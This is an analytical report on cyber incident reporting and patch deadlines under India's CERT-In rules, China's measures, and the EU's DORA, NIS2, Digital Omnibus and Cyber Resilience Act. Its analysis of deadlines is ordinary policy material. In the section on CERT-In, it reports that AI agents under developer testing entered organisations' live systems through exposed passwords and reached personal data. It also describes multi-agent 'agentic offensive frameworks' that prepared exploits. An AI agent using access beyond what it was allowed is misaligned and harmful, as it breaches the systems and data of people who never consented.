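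CERT-In had already answered part of the objection by accepting incomplete reports. A phone call reporting an incident takes a few minutes, and it can be useful if several other companies have reported the same thing that morning. But the call may lead to more work, because CERT-In can require further information and choose the format and deadline, "up to and including near real-time". The people who must supply it are often the ones trying to remove the intruder.

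BSA made a stronger case about the FAQs. A company that follows their narrower list of incidents is relying on a document that CERT-In says has no legal force. Even the narrower list is broad, because it sets no minimum size for a data breach. BSA gave the example of an email sent to the wrong colleague, which a company might record internally as a breach even though it harmed nobody. BSA's members would bear much of the cost of reporting, and many of them are third-party service providers, which BSA also wanted to exempt. The government kept the six-hour deadline.

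### Evidence on compliance

Few organisations seem to have met the deadline in the rule's first months. MediaNama's *No details on how many entities have complied with CERT-In’s cybersecurity directions* (2023) reports CERT-In's replies to the Indian news site's freedom of information requests. CERT-In disclosed that only 15 entities had reported incidents within six hours, and it had generally not asked organisations whether they were complying. Between late June 2022 and the end of January 2023, 1,227 organisations registered or updated a contact person, probably the easiest requirement, in a country with more than 1.4 million active registered companies.

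The figure of 15 does not measure how many organisations reported late or had nothing to report, but it is far smaller than the official number of incidents. The government counted 1.15 million in 2023, 1.87 million in 2024 and about 2.4 million in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *24.38 lakh cyber security incidents reported in 2025* (2026). Unless compliance rose greatly, CERT-In must learn of most incidents in other ways, such as its own monitoring. The six-hour rule may therefore add little to what CERT-In knows about overall trends, although a report from inside a victim's network contains details that outside monitoring cannot supply.

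Compliance may well have improved since 2023, but outsiders will find it hard to check. The Wire reported that in November 2023 the government exempted CERT-In from freedom of information requests, except those about alleged corruption or human rights violations.

CERT-In gives each incident report a tracking number, analyses the incident and advises the victim on containment and recovery, according to Narayanan and colleagues. It may also ask for logs and other forensic data to assess the breach (Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2025*, 2025). A victim whose intruder is still active needs that advice quickly, but the Directions set no time limit for CERT-In's reply. If the victim reports after six hours and gets useful advice after two days, a shorter reporting deadline would make little difference.

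### What a six-hour report can still achieve

Suppose an intruder copies a company's customer database in 40 minutes, and the company notices 20 minutes later. Its report is due seven hours after the break-in, more than six hours after the theft ended. If the intruder instead goes unnoticed for 14 days, the median dwell time in Mandiant's investigations for 2025, the report is due 14 days and six hours after the break-in. Under a 72-hour limit it would be due after 17 days, so the six-hour limit shortens the total delay by only 16%.

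CERT-In says in its FAQs that even for hidden intrusions, the six hours still start when the organisation notices the incident, and that organisations should deploy controls to detect incidents. The reporting deadline itself gives them no incentive to do so, because the six hours start later for a company with poor monitoring than for one with good monitoring, and a company that never notices an intruder never has to report it.

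On 15 October 2026, CERT-In disclosed that AI agents had entered the live systems of organisations operating in India while the agents' developers were testing them over the internet. *Black October Gets Worse* (Pereira, 2026) reports that the agents used exposed passwords and careless access settings, ran commands, and reached business records and personal data. The organisations did not notice the intrusions, and CERT-In learned of them from the AI providers. The six-hour reporting period could start only when someone informed the organisations, however long after the intrusions that was.

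Pereira describes the providers' reports as voluntary, but they may be mandatory under the FAQs, which require a report from any entity that notices an incident and apply the rule to "any entity whatsoever". A foreign AI company whose agent breaks into an Indian server during a test might therefore have six hours to report it. A court would have to decide whether the Directions themselves apply that broadly.

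A later warning in CERT-In's *Advisories*, dated 20 November 2026, better shows how incident reports can help. It described two kinds of attack. In one, thieves alter a company's business records or its list of payment approvers, and the company's normal payment process then sends them the money. CERT-In knew about this from incident reports, including some about suppliers to government payment systems, and could warn other organisations. The method keeps working on new companies until they start checking changes to their records independently, so a warning remains useful for weeks. Reports that arrived after three days would have been almost as useful as reports that arrived after six hours.

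The other kind of attack used what CERT-In calls agentic offensive frameworks, in which several AI agents divide up the work of an intrusion. These attacks targeted companies, government organisations and universities. The agents quickly prepared exploits for known vulnerabilities, partly by analysing software updates. CERT-In says it discovered the attacks through its own threat hunting, which means searching for intruders without waiting for an alarm. It does not mention reports from victims, possibly because the victims had not noticed anything.

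The six-hour rule therefore relies on attackers working at human speed for some purposes but not others. It can't help a victim during an attack if the intruder finishes within a few hours. Its value as a warning to others depends on how fast the attackers move from one victim to the next. Six hours is a sensible limit for preserving evidence, whatever the attacker's speed, because CERT-In can tell the victim what to save before anyone restarts or wipes a machine. Keeping logs for 180 days also helps, although the BRICKSTORM spies stayed hidden for so long on average that even a compliant Indian company could have deleted the record of the break-in.

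### The Blueprint's six tiers

CERT-In addressed prevention more directly on 25 May 2026 in CERT-In's *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation in Digital Infrastructure* (2026). It argues that AI shortens the time attackers need to find and exploit a weakness, so the length of time a weakness stays open has become a critical risk. It gives no figures for attack speed and does not explain how it arrived at its recommended times:

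| Vulnerability | What CERT-In recommends |
|---|---|
| Known to be exploited, on internet-facing and "crown-jewel" systems | Contain immediately; patch, mitigate or remove exposure within 12 hours "where feasible" |
| Critical and exposed to outsiders | Patch, mitigate or remove exposure within 1 day |
| Known to be exploited, on internal systems | Patch or mitigate within 1 day, unless other protections are in place and documented |
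| Critical, on high-value internal systems | Patch or mitigate within 3 days |
| High severity | Patch or mitigate within 5 days, according to risk |
| No patch available | Use temporary measures until a fix exists |

Crown-jewel systems are the ones whose loss would harm an organisation most. The wording is somewhat unclear about whether the 12 hours apply to any exposed system and any crown-jewel system, or only to systems that are both. An exposed but unimportant server with an exploited flaw may therefore belong in the first tier, or it may not fall in any tier unless the flaw is also critical or high severity.

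More seriously, none of these times has a defined starting point. The 12 hours could start when the patch is released, when public evidence of exploitation first appears, when the vulnerability is added to the KEV catalog, or when a scan finds the flaw on the organisation's own network. In the insurer's story, the patch came out on day 0 and the vulnerability was added to the catalog on day 18. A company that counts from the listing could patch 18 days later than one that counts from the release, and both could tell an auditor that they work to a 12-hour limit.

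This example assumes that the times run from when an organisation could first know that a tier applies. The insurer's file-transfer server would have been in the second tier from day 0, because outsiders could reach it and run commands on it, so the insurer would have had one day to patch or disconnect all three copies. On day 18, when CISA listed the flaw, the first tier would have given it 12 hours for the forgotten third copy. Meeting either deadline would have prevented the break-in on day 21, provided the insurer knew that the third server existed. CERT-In addresses this by advising organisations to identify all their critical and internet-facing systems in the first week of its suggested programme, and to keep monitoring what outsiders can reach.

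The lower tiers may be harder to follow than the first. Patching every high-severity vulnerability within five days is a heavy load, and the Blueprint does not offset it by letting less dangerous flaws wait, as CISA's latest directive does. CERT-In qualifies the five-day deadline with the phrase "based on risk prioritisation" and recommends ranking vulnerabilities by known exploitation and by EPSS, a score that estimates how likely attackers are to use a flaw. An organisation that follows this advice will often, and reasonably, take longer than five days to patch a high-severity flaw.

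### Twelve hours is a limit for containment

The headline of Infosecurity Magazine's *India's CERT-In Sets 12-Hour Patch Deadline for Exposed Flaws* is stricter than the guidance. The article explains that CERT-In calls the times indicative and leaves organisations to apply them according to how critical and how exposed a system is. Instead of patching within 12 hours, an organisation can mitigate the flaw, for example by switching off the vulnerable feature, or remove the exposure by taking the system off the internet.

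Few organisations could patch within 12 hours, since they usually take weeks, and a rushed patch can itself cause an outage. Blocking outside access to a server can take only minutes if somebody on duty knows which server it is and has permission to act. If CERT-In had accepted only patches, most organisations would probably have ignored the 12-hour deadline.

Suppose attackers reach 5% of vulnerable servers a day. By the formula for the chance of attack, a company that contains the flaw 12 hours after learning of it has a 2.5% chance of being attacked in the meantime, and one that takes three days has a 14% chance. If attackers reach half of all vulnerable servers a day, the chances rise to 29% and 88%, so most companies that act within 12 hours would still avoid an attack before containing the flaw.

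These chances are measured from the moment the company learns of the flaw. The first tier covers only vulnerabilities that somebody has already exploited, so it doesn't help the earliest victims. The second tier can protect them because it applies to any critical flaw that outsiders can reach, whether or not anyone has attacked it. It allows one day, while CISA allows three for even the most dangerous unexploited flaws.

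For zero-days, the last tier, CERT-In suggests isolating the system, restricting access to it, filtering incoming traffic, disabling the vulnerable feature or monitoring the system more closely. Monitoring is the weakest of these measures because it doesn't stop an attack by itself, and against an intruder who needs 40 minutes it helps only if someone is ready to respond at any hour. CERT-In sets no time limit for these measures, though the 12-hour limit would presumably also apply to a zero-day being exploited on an important exposed system.

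CERT-In recommends automating parts of incident response, including the isolation of infected machines, but wants a person to approve critical actions. This is prudent, because software that can disconnect a hospital's records system by itself could do as much damage as an intruder. The need for approval can delay containment, though, if an attack comes at night and no manager answers the phone. A company could avoid much of that delay by deciding in advance which systems the night staff may disconnect without asking.

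Although the guidance is voluntary, CERT-In could make parts of it compulsory in particular cases. The 2022 Directions require organisations to take protective and preventive action related to cyber incidents when CERT-In orders it, by the deadline it sets. If attackers were using a flaw in a widely installed product, CERT-In could probably order named organisations to disconnect it within 12 hours, and those that disobeyed could face the prison term and the fine. Such orders might do more good than a general 12-hour law, which would also apply to companies that cannot comply.

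### Six hours for AI incidents too

CERT-In repeated the six-hour reporting rule unchanged in the Blueprint and again on 4 November 2026 in guidelines on auditing the security of AI systems. Government bodies and private companies must report all AI-related security incidents within six hours, according to Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026). They must also classify each AI system as low, moderate, high or critical risk, keep audit logs for 180 days, and be able to trace changes to training data, prompts and settings.

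The guidelines do not state their legal basis, when they apply or what happens to organisations that ignore them, as Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026) points out. These omissions hardly matter for reporting, because the Directions of 2022 already listed attacks on AI systems among their 20 types of incident. They also listed unauthorised access to any IT system, which covers a company whose server has been entered by someone else's AI agent.

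The new logging advice could be more useful than the repeated deadline. When an AI agent does something harmful, investigators need to know what instructions it had and which tools it could use, and ordinary system logs may not record either. An early report helps CERT-In much more if those records still exist.

### China's one-hour limit

China sets even shorter reporting deadlines for some organisations. Under national measures that took effect on 1 November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report serious incidents within one hour, central government bodies within two hours, and other network operators within four. A separate Chinese rule covers vulnerabilities in products.

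| | India | China |
|---|---|---|
| Start event | Noticing the incident or being told of it | Learning of an incident that meets the threshold |
| First report | 6 hours | 1, 2 or 4 hours, depending on the organisation |
| Threshold | 20 listed types, with no minimum size in the Directions | "Relatively major" or worse, such as a leak of over a million people's data |
| Later report | Further details "within reasonable time" | Full report within 30 days of the end of the response |

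The Chinese system is designed to pass news up to the central government. When critical infrastructure suffers an incident in one of the two highest grades, the sector's regulator has half an hour to inform the national authorities. Beijing could know about an attack on a power grid 90 minutes after the operator does. This looks like a rule for managing national emergencies, since officials need to know quickly about a blackout or a halted payment system however long the intruder took to cause it.

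The Chinese deadline, like the Indian one, does nothing about intruders that an operator has not discovered. It also depends on grading the incident first, but an hour after discovering a theft, a company rarely knows whether it has lost the data of 50,000 people or five million. The measures allow for some of this uncertainty by letting operators report the basic facts first and explain the cause later.

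China's threshold spares its officials the many minor reports that BSA predicted for India, but it could also keep them from noticing a campaign against many small targets. Suppose an attacker's software steals 10,000 customer records from each of 500 shops. The attacker now has five million records, but each shop is far below the million-person threshold, so none has to report unless the theft meets another of the criteria. In India, all 500 would have to report within six hours of noticing, and CERT-In could recognise the pattern from the first few dozen reports, if that many shops noticed and knew about the rule.

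## EU incident reporting: DORA for finance and NIS2 for other sectors

Financial firms in the EU follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Like network operators in China, they have to grade an incident before their shortest reporting deadline starts, but they do not have to count stolen records first, because they must report any break-in that may expose data, whatever its size. Hospitals, energy companies, transport operators and many other organisations follow NIS2, the EU's general directive on cyber security.

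### DORA's three reports

The deadlines are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025), which fills in details that DORA left open. A firm sends its supervisor three reports:

| Report | Deadline | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Initial notification | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it | What happened, when the firm detected it, why it counts as major, which EU countries it affects |
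| Intermediate report | 72 hours after sending the initial notification, with an update once normal business resumes | When the incident began, the attacker's techniques, the services affected, temporary repairs |
| Final report | One month after the latest intermediate report | Root causes, how the firm resolved the incident, costs and losses |

A firm that cannot meet a deadline must tell its supervisor before the deadline passes and explain why.

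The Commission kept the first report short so as not to burden staff still handling the incident. It wanted the deadlines to balance supervisors' need for quick information against firms' need for time to get the facts right, and to match NIS2 as far as possible. It did not mention how fast attackers work.

The reports are meant to help supervisors oversee each firm and to stop problems from spreading through the financial sector. The deadlines suit the first purpose better. Other firms can protect themselves by checking their systems for indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack such as a malicious file or the attacker's internet address. But a firm doesn't have to supply these until the intermediate report, up to 72 hours after the first report, which is too late if the attacker's software tries to break into every insurer in one night.

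DORA lets financial firms notify supervisors of a significant threat before it has done any harm, and include indicators of compromise if they have them. A bank that blocks a new kind of attack at midnight could help others by morning if it reported the attack, but it doesn't have to report it.

The European Supervisory Authorities, the three EU bodies that drafted the rules, first proposed counting the deadlines for the intermediate and final reports from when the incident was classified. After firms objected, the authorities counted each deadline from the previous report instead. According to a paper published by the Council of the EU, this gave firms up to 24 hours more for the intermediate report and at least 72 hours more for the final one. The extra time does not harm the final report, but the indicators in the intermediate report may arrive later.

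### When an incident counts as major

The Commission defined a major incident in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024). The incident must first affect critical services. It does so if it affects systems that support a critical or important function, or a financial service that needs authorisation, or if somebody has maliciously broken into the firm's systems. It is then major if the break-in may result in data losses, or if it meets at least two of these thresholds:

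| Criterion | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | Over 10% of the service's clients, over 100,000 clients, over 30% of the financial firms it deals with, over 10% of daily transactions, or any especially important client |
| Reputation | Media coverage, repeated complaints, a likely breach of regulations or a serious loss of clients |
| Duration and downtime | The incident lasts over 24 hours, or a service that supports a critical function is down for over 2 hours |
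| Geographical spread | Effects in at least two EU countries |
| Data losses | Damage to data, or its exposure, that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulations |
| Cost | Over €100,000, or likely to exceed it |

Firms may estimate the number of clients, the transactions and the costs if they cannot count them yet.

The rule on break-ins matters most when attackers are fast, because it has no minimum duration, cost or number of clients. A theft that takes 40 minutes is as reportable as one that takes five days. The Commission explains in the preamble that an intrusion may meet few of the other criteria and still lead to a serious data leak.

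The preamble and the articles differ on which break-ins count as major. The Commission writes in the preamble that malicious access to systems supporting critical or important functions should always count, while the articles refer to the firm's systems in general. Only the articles are binding, so an insurer should report a break-in to a forgotten file-transfer server even if it could argue that the server supports nothing critical.

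Reporting is slower for a series of small incidents. A firm must treat them as one major incident if they have the same apparent cause, occur at least twice within six months and together qualify as major, but it has to check for such patterns only once a month. If an attacker's software caused 30 minor outages in one night, the supervisor might not hear of them for weeks. A monthly check is frequent enough for the Commission's stated purpose of revealing weaknesses in how a firm manages risk, but much too infrequent to serve as a warning.

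### A 40-minute theft, hour by hour

Suppose an EU insurer runs the file-transfer server from the earlier example. An intruder's software breaks in at 1 a.m. on a Saturday and has copied the claims files by 1:40 a.m.

| Time | Hours since break-in | Event | Effect under DORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday 01:00 | 0 | The intruder breaks in | None, because nobody has noticed |
| 01:40 | 0.7 | The theft ends | None |
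| 09:00 | 8 | An analyst finds the break-in | The 24-hour limit starts; the incident already qualifies as major |
| 10:00 | 9 | A manager classifies it as major, and staff disconnect the server | The 4-hour limit starts |
| Just after 12:00 | 11 | The server has been down for over 2 hours | The downtime threshold is met, if the service supports a critical function |
| 14:00 | 13 | | The 4-hour limit ends |
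| Sunday 01:00 | 24 | Staff are still removing the intruder's tools | The duration threshold is about to be met |
| Sunday 09:00 | 32 | | The 24-hour limit would have ended |

The manager can classify the incident without knowing how many clients have lost data, what the theft will cost or whether it affects another country. Without the rule on break-ins, the insurer's incident would have to meet two thresholds. Downtime and duration would together count as only one, because they belong to the same criterion.

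Duration is a poor measure of a fast theft. The Commission counts it from the start of the incident until the firm resolves it, so it depends more on the cleanup than on the attack. If the insurer finished the cleanup in 20 hours, the incident would not meet the 24-hour threshold, although the thief would have the same files. Duration works better for slow intrusions. If a firm discovers a spy and its logs show that he broke in two weeks earlier, the incident has already passed the threshold.

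The insurer may be able to wait past Saturday afternoon to report. When a deadline falls on a weekend or bank holiday, a firm has until noon on the next working day. Here that is Monday, 59 hours after the break-in, or Tuesday, 83 hours after it, if Monday is a bank holiday.

This extension does not apply to the first two reports from banks, trading venue operators, central counterparties (which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets) or financial firms that count as essential or important under NIS2. Supervisors can also withdraw it from other firms that matter to the whole financial system. A bank in the insurer's position would therefore have to report by 2 p.m. on Saturday.

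The Commission added the extension to avoid burdening firms disproportionately, which is reasonable for a small investment adviser with no weekend staff. But an attacker can choose to strike one insurer on a Friday night and reach many others before the first report is due. The extension therefore leaves enough time to warn other firms only if attacks spread at a human pace.

### When classification takes more than a day

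The limit of 24 hours from awareness looks like a safeguard against slow classification, but it does little. If a firm has not classified an incident as major within 24 hours of becoming aware of it and does so later, the limit no longer applies. The firm then has four hours from classification, however late that is. Let c be the number of hours between awareness and classification. On a working day, the first report is due this many hours after awareness:

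- min(c + 4, 24), if c is 24 or less
- c + 4, if c is more than 24

| Hours taken to classify | First report due, in hours after awareness |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 12 | 16 |
| 23 | 24 |
| 25 | 29 |
| 72 | 76 |

The 24-hour limit affects the reporting deadline only when classification takes between 20 and 24 hours, and then it makes the report due at most four hours earlier. A manager who is close to classifying an incident in the 23rd hour gets more time to report it by waiting until after the 24th.

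This matters most for attacks that don't involve a break-in. Suppose a flood of junk traffic makes an insurer's online claims page unavailable to 12% of the clients who use it. The insurer does not consider the page critical, so the two-hour downtime threshold does not apply. There are no complaints, press reports or large costs. The incident meets the threshold for clients in the first hour but does not meet a second threshold until it has lasted more than 24 hours.

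If the insurer notices the flood an hour after it starts, it classifies the incident about 23 hours later. The 24-hour limit makes the report due 25 hours after the start, about three hours earlier than the slow threshold would otherwise allow. If the insurer notices the flood immediately, it classifies the incident just over 24 hours after becoming aware of it, so the limit no longer applies. The report is then due 28 hours after the start, which is later than if the insurer had taken an hour to notice the flood.

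Low-impact floods of this kind made up 51% of the 8,257 incidents that ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, analysed for 2025, as Muncaster (2026) reports in *EU Auditors Warn Information-Sharing Gaps Are Hindering Cyber Incident*. A late report about one of them usually does little harm. The loophole is more worrying when a firm has an alert that may or may not be a real break-in, because neither regulation limits how long the firm can take to decide. Neither defines "aware" either, so it is unclear whether a firm is aware of an alert that nobody has read, the same doubt that India's "noticing" leaves.

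Supervisors can discourage delay because the first report must give the times of detection and classification, which lets them ask a firm why, for example, three days passed between the two. The intermediate report adds the time when the incident occurred. DORA also requires the European Supervisory Authorities to report each year on the number, nature and cost of major incidents. If they also published the typical gaps between occurrence, detection and classification, regulators would have a much better basis for setting deadlines than the figures security companies collect from their own customers. Finance and banking accounted for 6% of the incidents ENISA counted, or about 500, but this gives only a rough idea of the sector's share because ENISA's incidents are not the same as DORA's major incidents.

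### Scanning and patching under DORA

DORA sets no fixed deadline for installing patches. Its detailed rules on vulnerabilities are in Article 10 of a separate regulation, 2024/1774. According to the text in Advisera's *Article 10*, financial firms must follow reliable sources of information about vulnerabilities and scan their systems automatically, as often as each system's importance and risk require. They must scan systems that support critical or important functions at least once a week. Firms must also set their own deadlines for installing patches and decide what happens when they cannot meet them.

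Weekly scans are a great improvement on the monthly scans US cloud providers used to run, but they are still slow compared with the attacks that worry regulators. A flaw that becomes public at a random moment waits an average of three and a half days for the next scan. If the daily chance of attack is 5%, a server exposed for that long has a 16% chance of being attacked before the scan. If the daily chance is 50%, that rises to 91%. If CISA listed a flaw at a random moment, its three-day deadline would expire before the next weekly scan more than half the time.

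A firm that follows vendors' announcements can start sooner if it knows it runs the affected software. Regular scans also help, because they can find forgotten machines like the insurer's third server.

Letting firms set their own patch deadlines works only if supervisors challenge those deadlines. A bank that allows itself 60 days to patch an exposed, critical flaw could meet its deadline every time and still be easy to attack.

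### NIS2: a day, three days and a month

Financial firms covered by DORA report under it instead of NIS2. For everyone else, the reporting steps are in Article 23 of the directive, which Osborne Clarke's *NIS 2 Directive* reproduces with the amendments now under discussion:

| | DORA | NIS2 |
|---|---|---|
| First report | 4 hours after classification, with a 24-hour limit that lapses if classification comes later | 24 hours after becoming aware of a significant incident |
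| Second report | 72 hours after the first report | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| Final report | One month after the latest intermediate report | One month after the second report, or after the organisation has dealt with a longer incident |
| Weekends | Some firms can wait until noon on the next working day | No extension |

If the same intruder stole from a hospital that Saturday and the hospital realised at 9 a.m. how serious the incident was, its first report would be due at 9 a.m. on Sunday. That is later than the bank's deadline but more than a day before the insurer's.

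According to the directive's preamble, reporting is staged to balance speed with detail. Quick reports are meant to limit the spread of an incident and let victims ask for help, while detailed reports later are meant to let everyone learn from it. The 24-hour report, called an early warning, therefore only has to state whether the organisation suspects a malicious act and whether other countries might be affected. The organisation follows up within 72 hours with a first assessment of the damage and any indicators of compromise.

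An incident is significant if it has caused or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to other people. For cloud providers, data centres and similar companies, a separate European Commission regulation defines when an incident is significant. One criterion is an apparently malicious break-in that could cause severe disruption.

NIS2 also sets a target time for replying to the victim, which India's rules do not. The national incident response team (CSIRT) should answer an early warning within 24 hours where possible, and advise on containment if the victim asks. Help may therefore arrive two days after the victim noticed the attack. That is useful against a spy who has been in the network for months, but not against a ransomware crew that starts work within an hour or two.

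An early warning protects other organisations only if the authorities pass it on. Muncaster reports that in September 2026 the European Court of Auditors said the weak point of the EU's cyber security spending was insufficient information sharing. Unclear roles hamper cooperation between the national response teams and the network that handles large crises. National security laws restrict what countries can share, and some countries have been slow to turn NIS2 into national law. Two of the hubs for a planned European alert system had not started work, and the system still lacked a common way of classifying incidents.

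These delays could easily be longer than the difference between a 24-hour and a 72-hour deadline. A hospital in Gdańsk gains nothing from a hospital in Lyon reporting within a day if the indicators reach it a week later. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster that the EU should copy CISA's system for automatically sharing indicators in a form that other organisations' software can read at once. Automatic sharing would help more against fast attackers than another cut in the reporting deadline, though false indicators would also spread quickly and could lead firms to block harmless traffic.

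The detailed final reports are still worth having because those that explain the cause would supply much of the information ENISA lacks. According to Muncaster, ENISA knew how the attacker got in for only about 5% of intrusions, and it attributed 60% of those to exploited vulnerabilities.

### The Digital Omnibus

One theft can require several reports. The insurer would also have to tell the data protection authority under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, because the claims files contain personal data. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point for companies' reports, run by ENISA, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. According to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting*, it would cover reports under NIS2, DORA, the GDPR and the laws on critical infrastructure and electronic identity. It would also cover reports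 under the Cyber Resilience Act, which has required manufacturers to report exploited flaws in their products since September 2026 (Business Quarter, *EU cyber reporting rules enter force*, 2026).

The proposal would mainly change where companies send reports, rather than when they send them. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that organisations under NIS2 would keep the same reporting triggers, contents and deadlines, and that the portal would forward their reports to the national authorities. Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package* covers the longer deadline for reporting personal data breaches under the GDPR. Companies would have 96 hours instead of 72 and would report only breaches that pose a high risk to people.

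For the insurer, this would move the report to the data protection authority from Tuesday morning to Wednesday morning. The extra day matters little, because the thief finished on Saturday and the authority mainly wants to know whether the insurer protected its clients' data. The higher threshold could matter more, because many small companies are outside both NIS2 and DORA, and a GDPR report may be the only incident report they ever send. As with China's threshold, a campaign against many small shops could then go unreported.

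Businesses broadly support a single entry point. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) welcomes it on behalf of technology companies but asks for further changes, including coverage of the AI Act. The paper also argues that the different deadlines force companies to send updates before they have anything useful to add. FEDMA's *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026), a joint statement by trade associations, calls the single entry point essential. Risk.net's *EU single portal faces battle to unify cyber incident reporting* reports that financial firms are less convinced that it would simplify their duties.

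In March 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden opposed the EU-level portal in their *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026). They argued that victims trust their national response teams, which help them handle the attack as well as receiving the report. They also argued that most organisations would gain little from a European portal because they operate in only one or a few countries. The governments feared that a single database of incidents from 27 countries would attract attackers, and that its failure would disrupt reporting everywhere. They proposed a website that tells companies where, when and how to report, and suggested aligning the deadlines and forms first.

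The security objection is serious because reports can describe weaknesses the victim has not yet fixed. A portal that only forwarded reports and then deleted them would be less dangerous, but it would make an attack that hits many countries at once harder to spot.

The governments largely won the argument within the Council, where national ministers negotiate EU laws. By the summer, more than a dozen countries supported a compromise that reduced ENISA's role to running an information point, according to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*. AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* records that the Council had expected to agree on the whole package in June but postponed the decision after eight countries led by Germany asked for more time.

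On 21 October 2026, the Council agreed its position on the Digital Omnibus. Each country would have a national entry point, and there would also be an EU-level information point, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The position also includes provisions on a harmonised framework and on cross-border incidents, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. It would lengthen deadlines and change which data breaches companies must report, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026).

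Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). Germany had got what it wanted on the portal, and the objections Rudl describes are about website cookies. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the two sides can negotiate only after that, so all the existing deadlines still apply in December 2026. Even if the negotiators kept the Commission's portal, companies would have to wait for it, because the Commission planned to give ENISA 18 months from the law's entry into force to build it (*Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, 2026).

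Attack speed played little part in the main arguments for and against the portal. *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft that the Council discussed in June, justifies the changes to incident reporting as a way to reduce duplicate paperwork. The six governments opened their paper by saying that "swift action is needed" against cyber threats, and warned that a new portal might make it harder to handle incidents promptly. But they based their case on trust, complexity and security, and did not discuss whether attackers had become faster.

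Less paperwork could still help against fast attackers. If the large bank in the Financial Stability Board's case study could replace most of its initial forms with one, its security team would save several hours while responding to an attack. National entry points would save a company that operates in one country nearly as much work as a European portal would. A bank with branches in ten countries would save less work with national entry points than with a portal, unless the new provisions let it report a cross-border incident only once.

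## Reporting exploited flaws in products: the EU Cyber Resilience Act and China's 48-hour rule

Under DORA and NIS2, the organisation that suffers a break-in has to report it. The Cyber Resilience Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, puts a similar duty on the company that made the vulnerable product. A manufacturer may have thousands of customers to warn, so its report could protect far more organisations than a single victim's report. But before it can report, the manufacturer usually has to learn of an attack on a computer it doesn't own.

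The EU Cyber Resilience Act covers practically all hardware and software that connects to a network (Ruohonen and Timmers, 2024, *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act*). Most of its requirements start in December 2027, but the reporting duty in Article 14 began on 11 September 2026 and also applies to products already on the market. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that this duty continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product.

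### What manufacturers must report

Article 14 requires three reports on an actively exploited vulnerability:

| Report | Deadline | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | The exploited vulnerability and, where known, the EU countries where the product is available |
| Vulnerability notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | The product, the general nature of the flaw and the exploit, and what users can do |
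| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other protective measure is available | Severity, impact, details of the fix and anything known about the attacker |

Manufacturers must also report severe incidents in their own systems that endanger their products, such as an attacker putting malicious code into a software update. The first two deadlines are the same as for exploited flaws, and the final report is due a month after the second one.

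The deadline for the final report on a vulnerability makes sense for a zero-day, but not for a flaw that attackers first exploit after the patch is released. In the invented case, the software company released its patch on day 0 and the first known attack came on day 16. Read literally, the Act made the final report due on day 14, two days before that attack. Regulators will presumably allow 14 days from when the company learns of the attack, but Article 14 doesn't provide for that.

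The manufacturer files each report once, on a platform run by ENISA. The report goes to ENISA and to the national response team of the country where the manufacturer makes most of its product security decisions. That team must pass it on "without delay" to its counterparts in the other EU countries where the product is available. The team also gives product safety authorities the information they need.

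The manufacturer must also tell affected users, and all users where appropriate, about the flaw and how to protect themselves. The Act sets no deadline in hours for this, so a manufacturer could meet every numerical deadline and still tell its customers nothing for a week. This gap is odd, because users are the people who can disconnect a vulnerable server. If the manufacturer does not inform users "in a timely manner", the national team may do so itself.

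The Act exempts the smallest firms from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. This is fair to a company with five employees, but thousands of other companies may depend on its software.

### The reporting platform so far

The platform opened on time (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated in October, the platform works only in English and companies cannot connect their own software to it. If it goes down, manufacturers have to wait to file their reports, though they may contact their national team directly in the meantime. An outage during a large attack would therefore slow the sharing of reports between countries.

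New users can file reports immediately, while the national team checks that they represent the manufacturer. The check becomes mandatory after 20 reports. This helps a company that has 24 hours to report and has never used the platform, but it also makes false reports easier to send.

The platform's timer shows the second report as due 48 hours after the first. A manufacturer that sends its early warning after two hours therefore sees a deadline of hour 50, although the law allows 72 hours. A manufacturer that waits the full 24 hours sees the correct deadline, so the timer slightly penalises fast reporting. ENISA plans to correct this.

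A more serious weakness is that, at launch, the platform did not record when a manufacturer became aware of exploitation (cyberresilienceact.eu, *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance*, 2026). Without that time, authorities cannot tell from a report whether the company met the 24-hour deadline, and they lose data that would help them judge whether 24 hours is the right limit. DORA, by contrast, requires financial firms to give the time of detection in their first report.

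The day before the reporting duty began, the German digital industry association Bitkom reported in *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) that only three in ten companies were prepared. The German government's first assessment was more positive, according to heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). It found in effect that the reporting process was running, but that problems remained with testing bodies and capacity. ENISA's first report on trends in the notifications is not due until September 2028.

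### The deadline starts only after somebody notices an attack

A vulnerability counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it on a system without the owner's permission. A flaw that a researcher finds in good faith does not meet this definition, however dangerous it is. The software company in the invented case knew about its flaw for 80 days before the patch. It would have had no duty to report the flaw during that time unless it learned of an attack.

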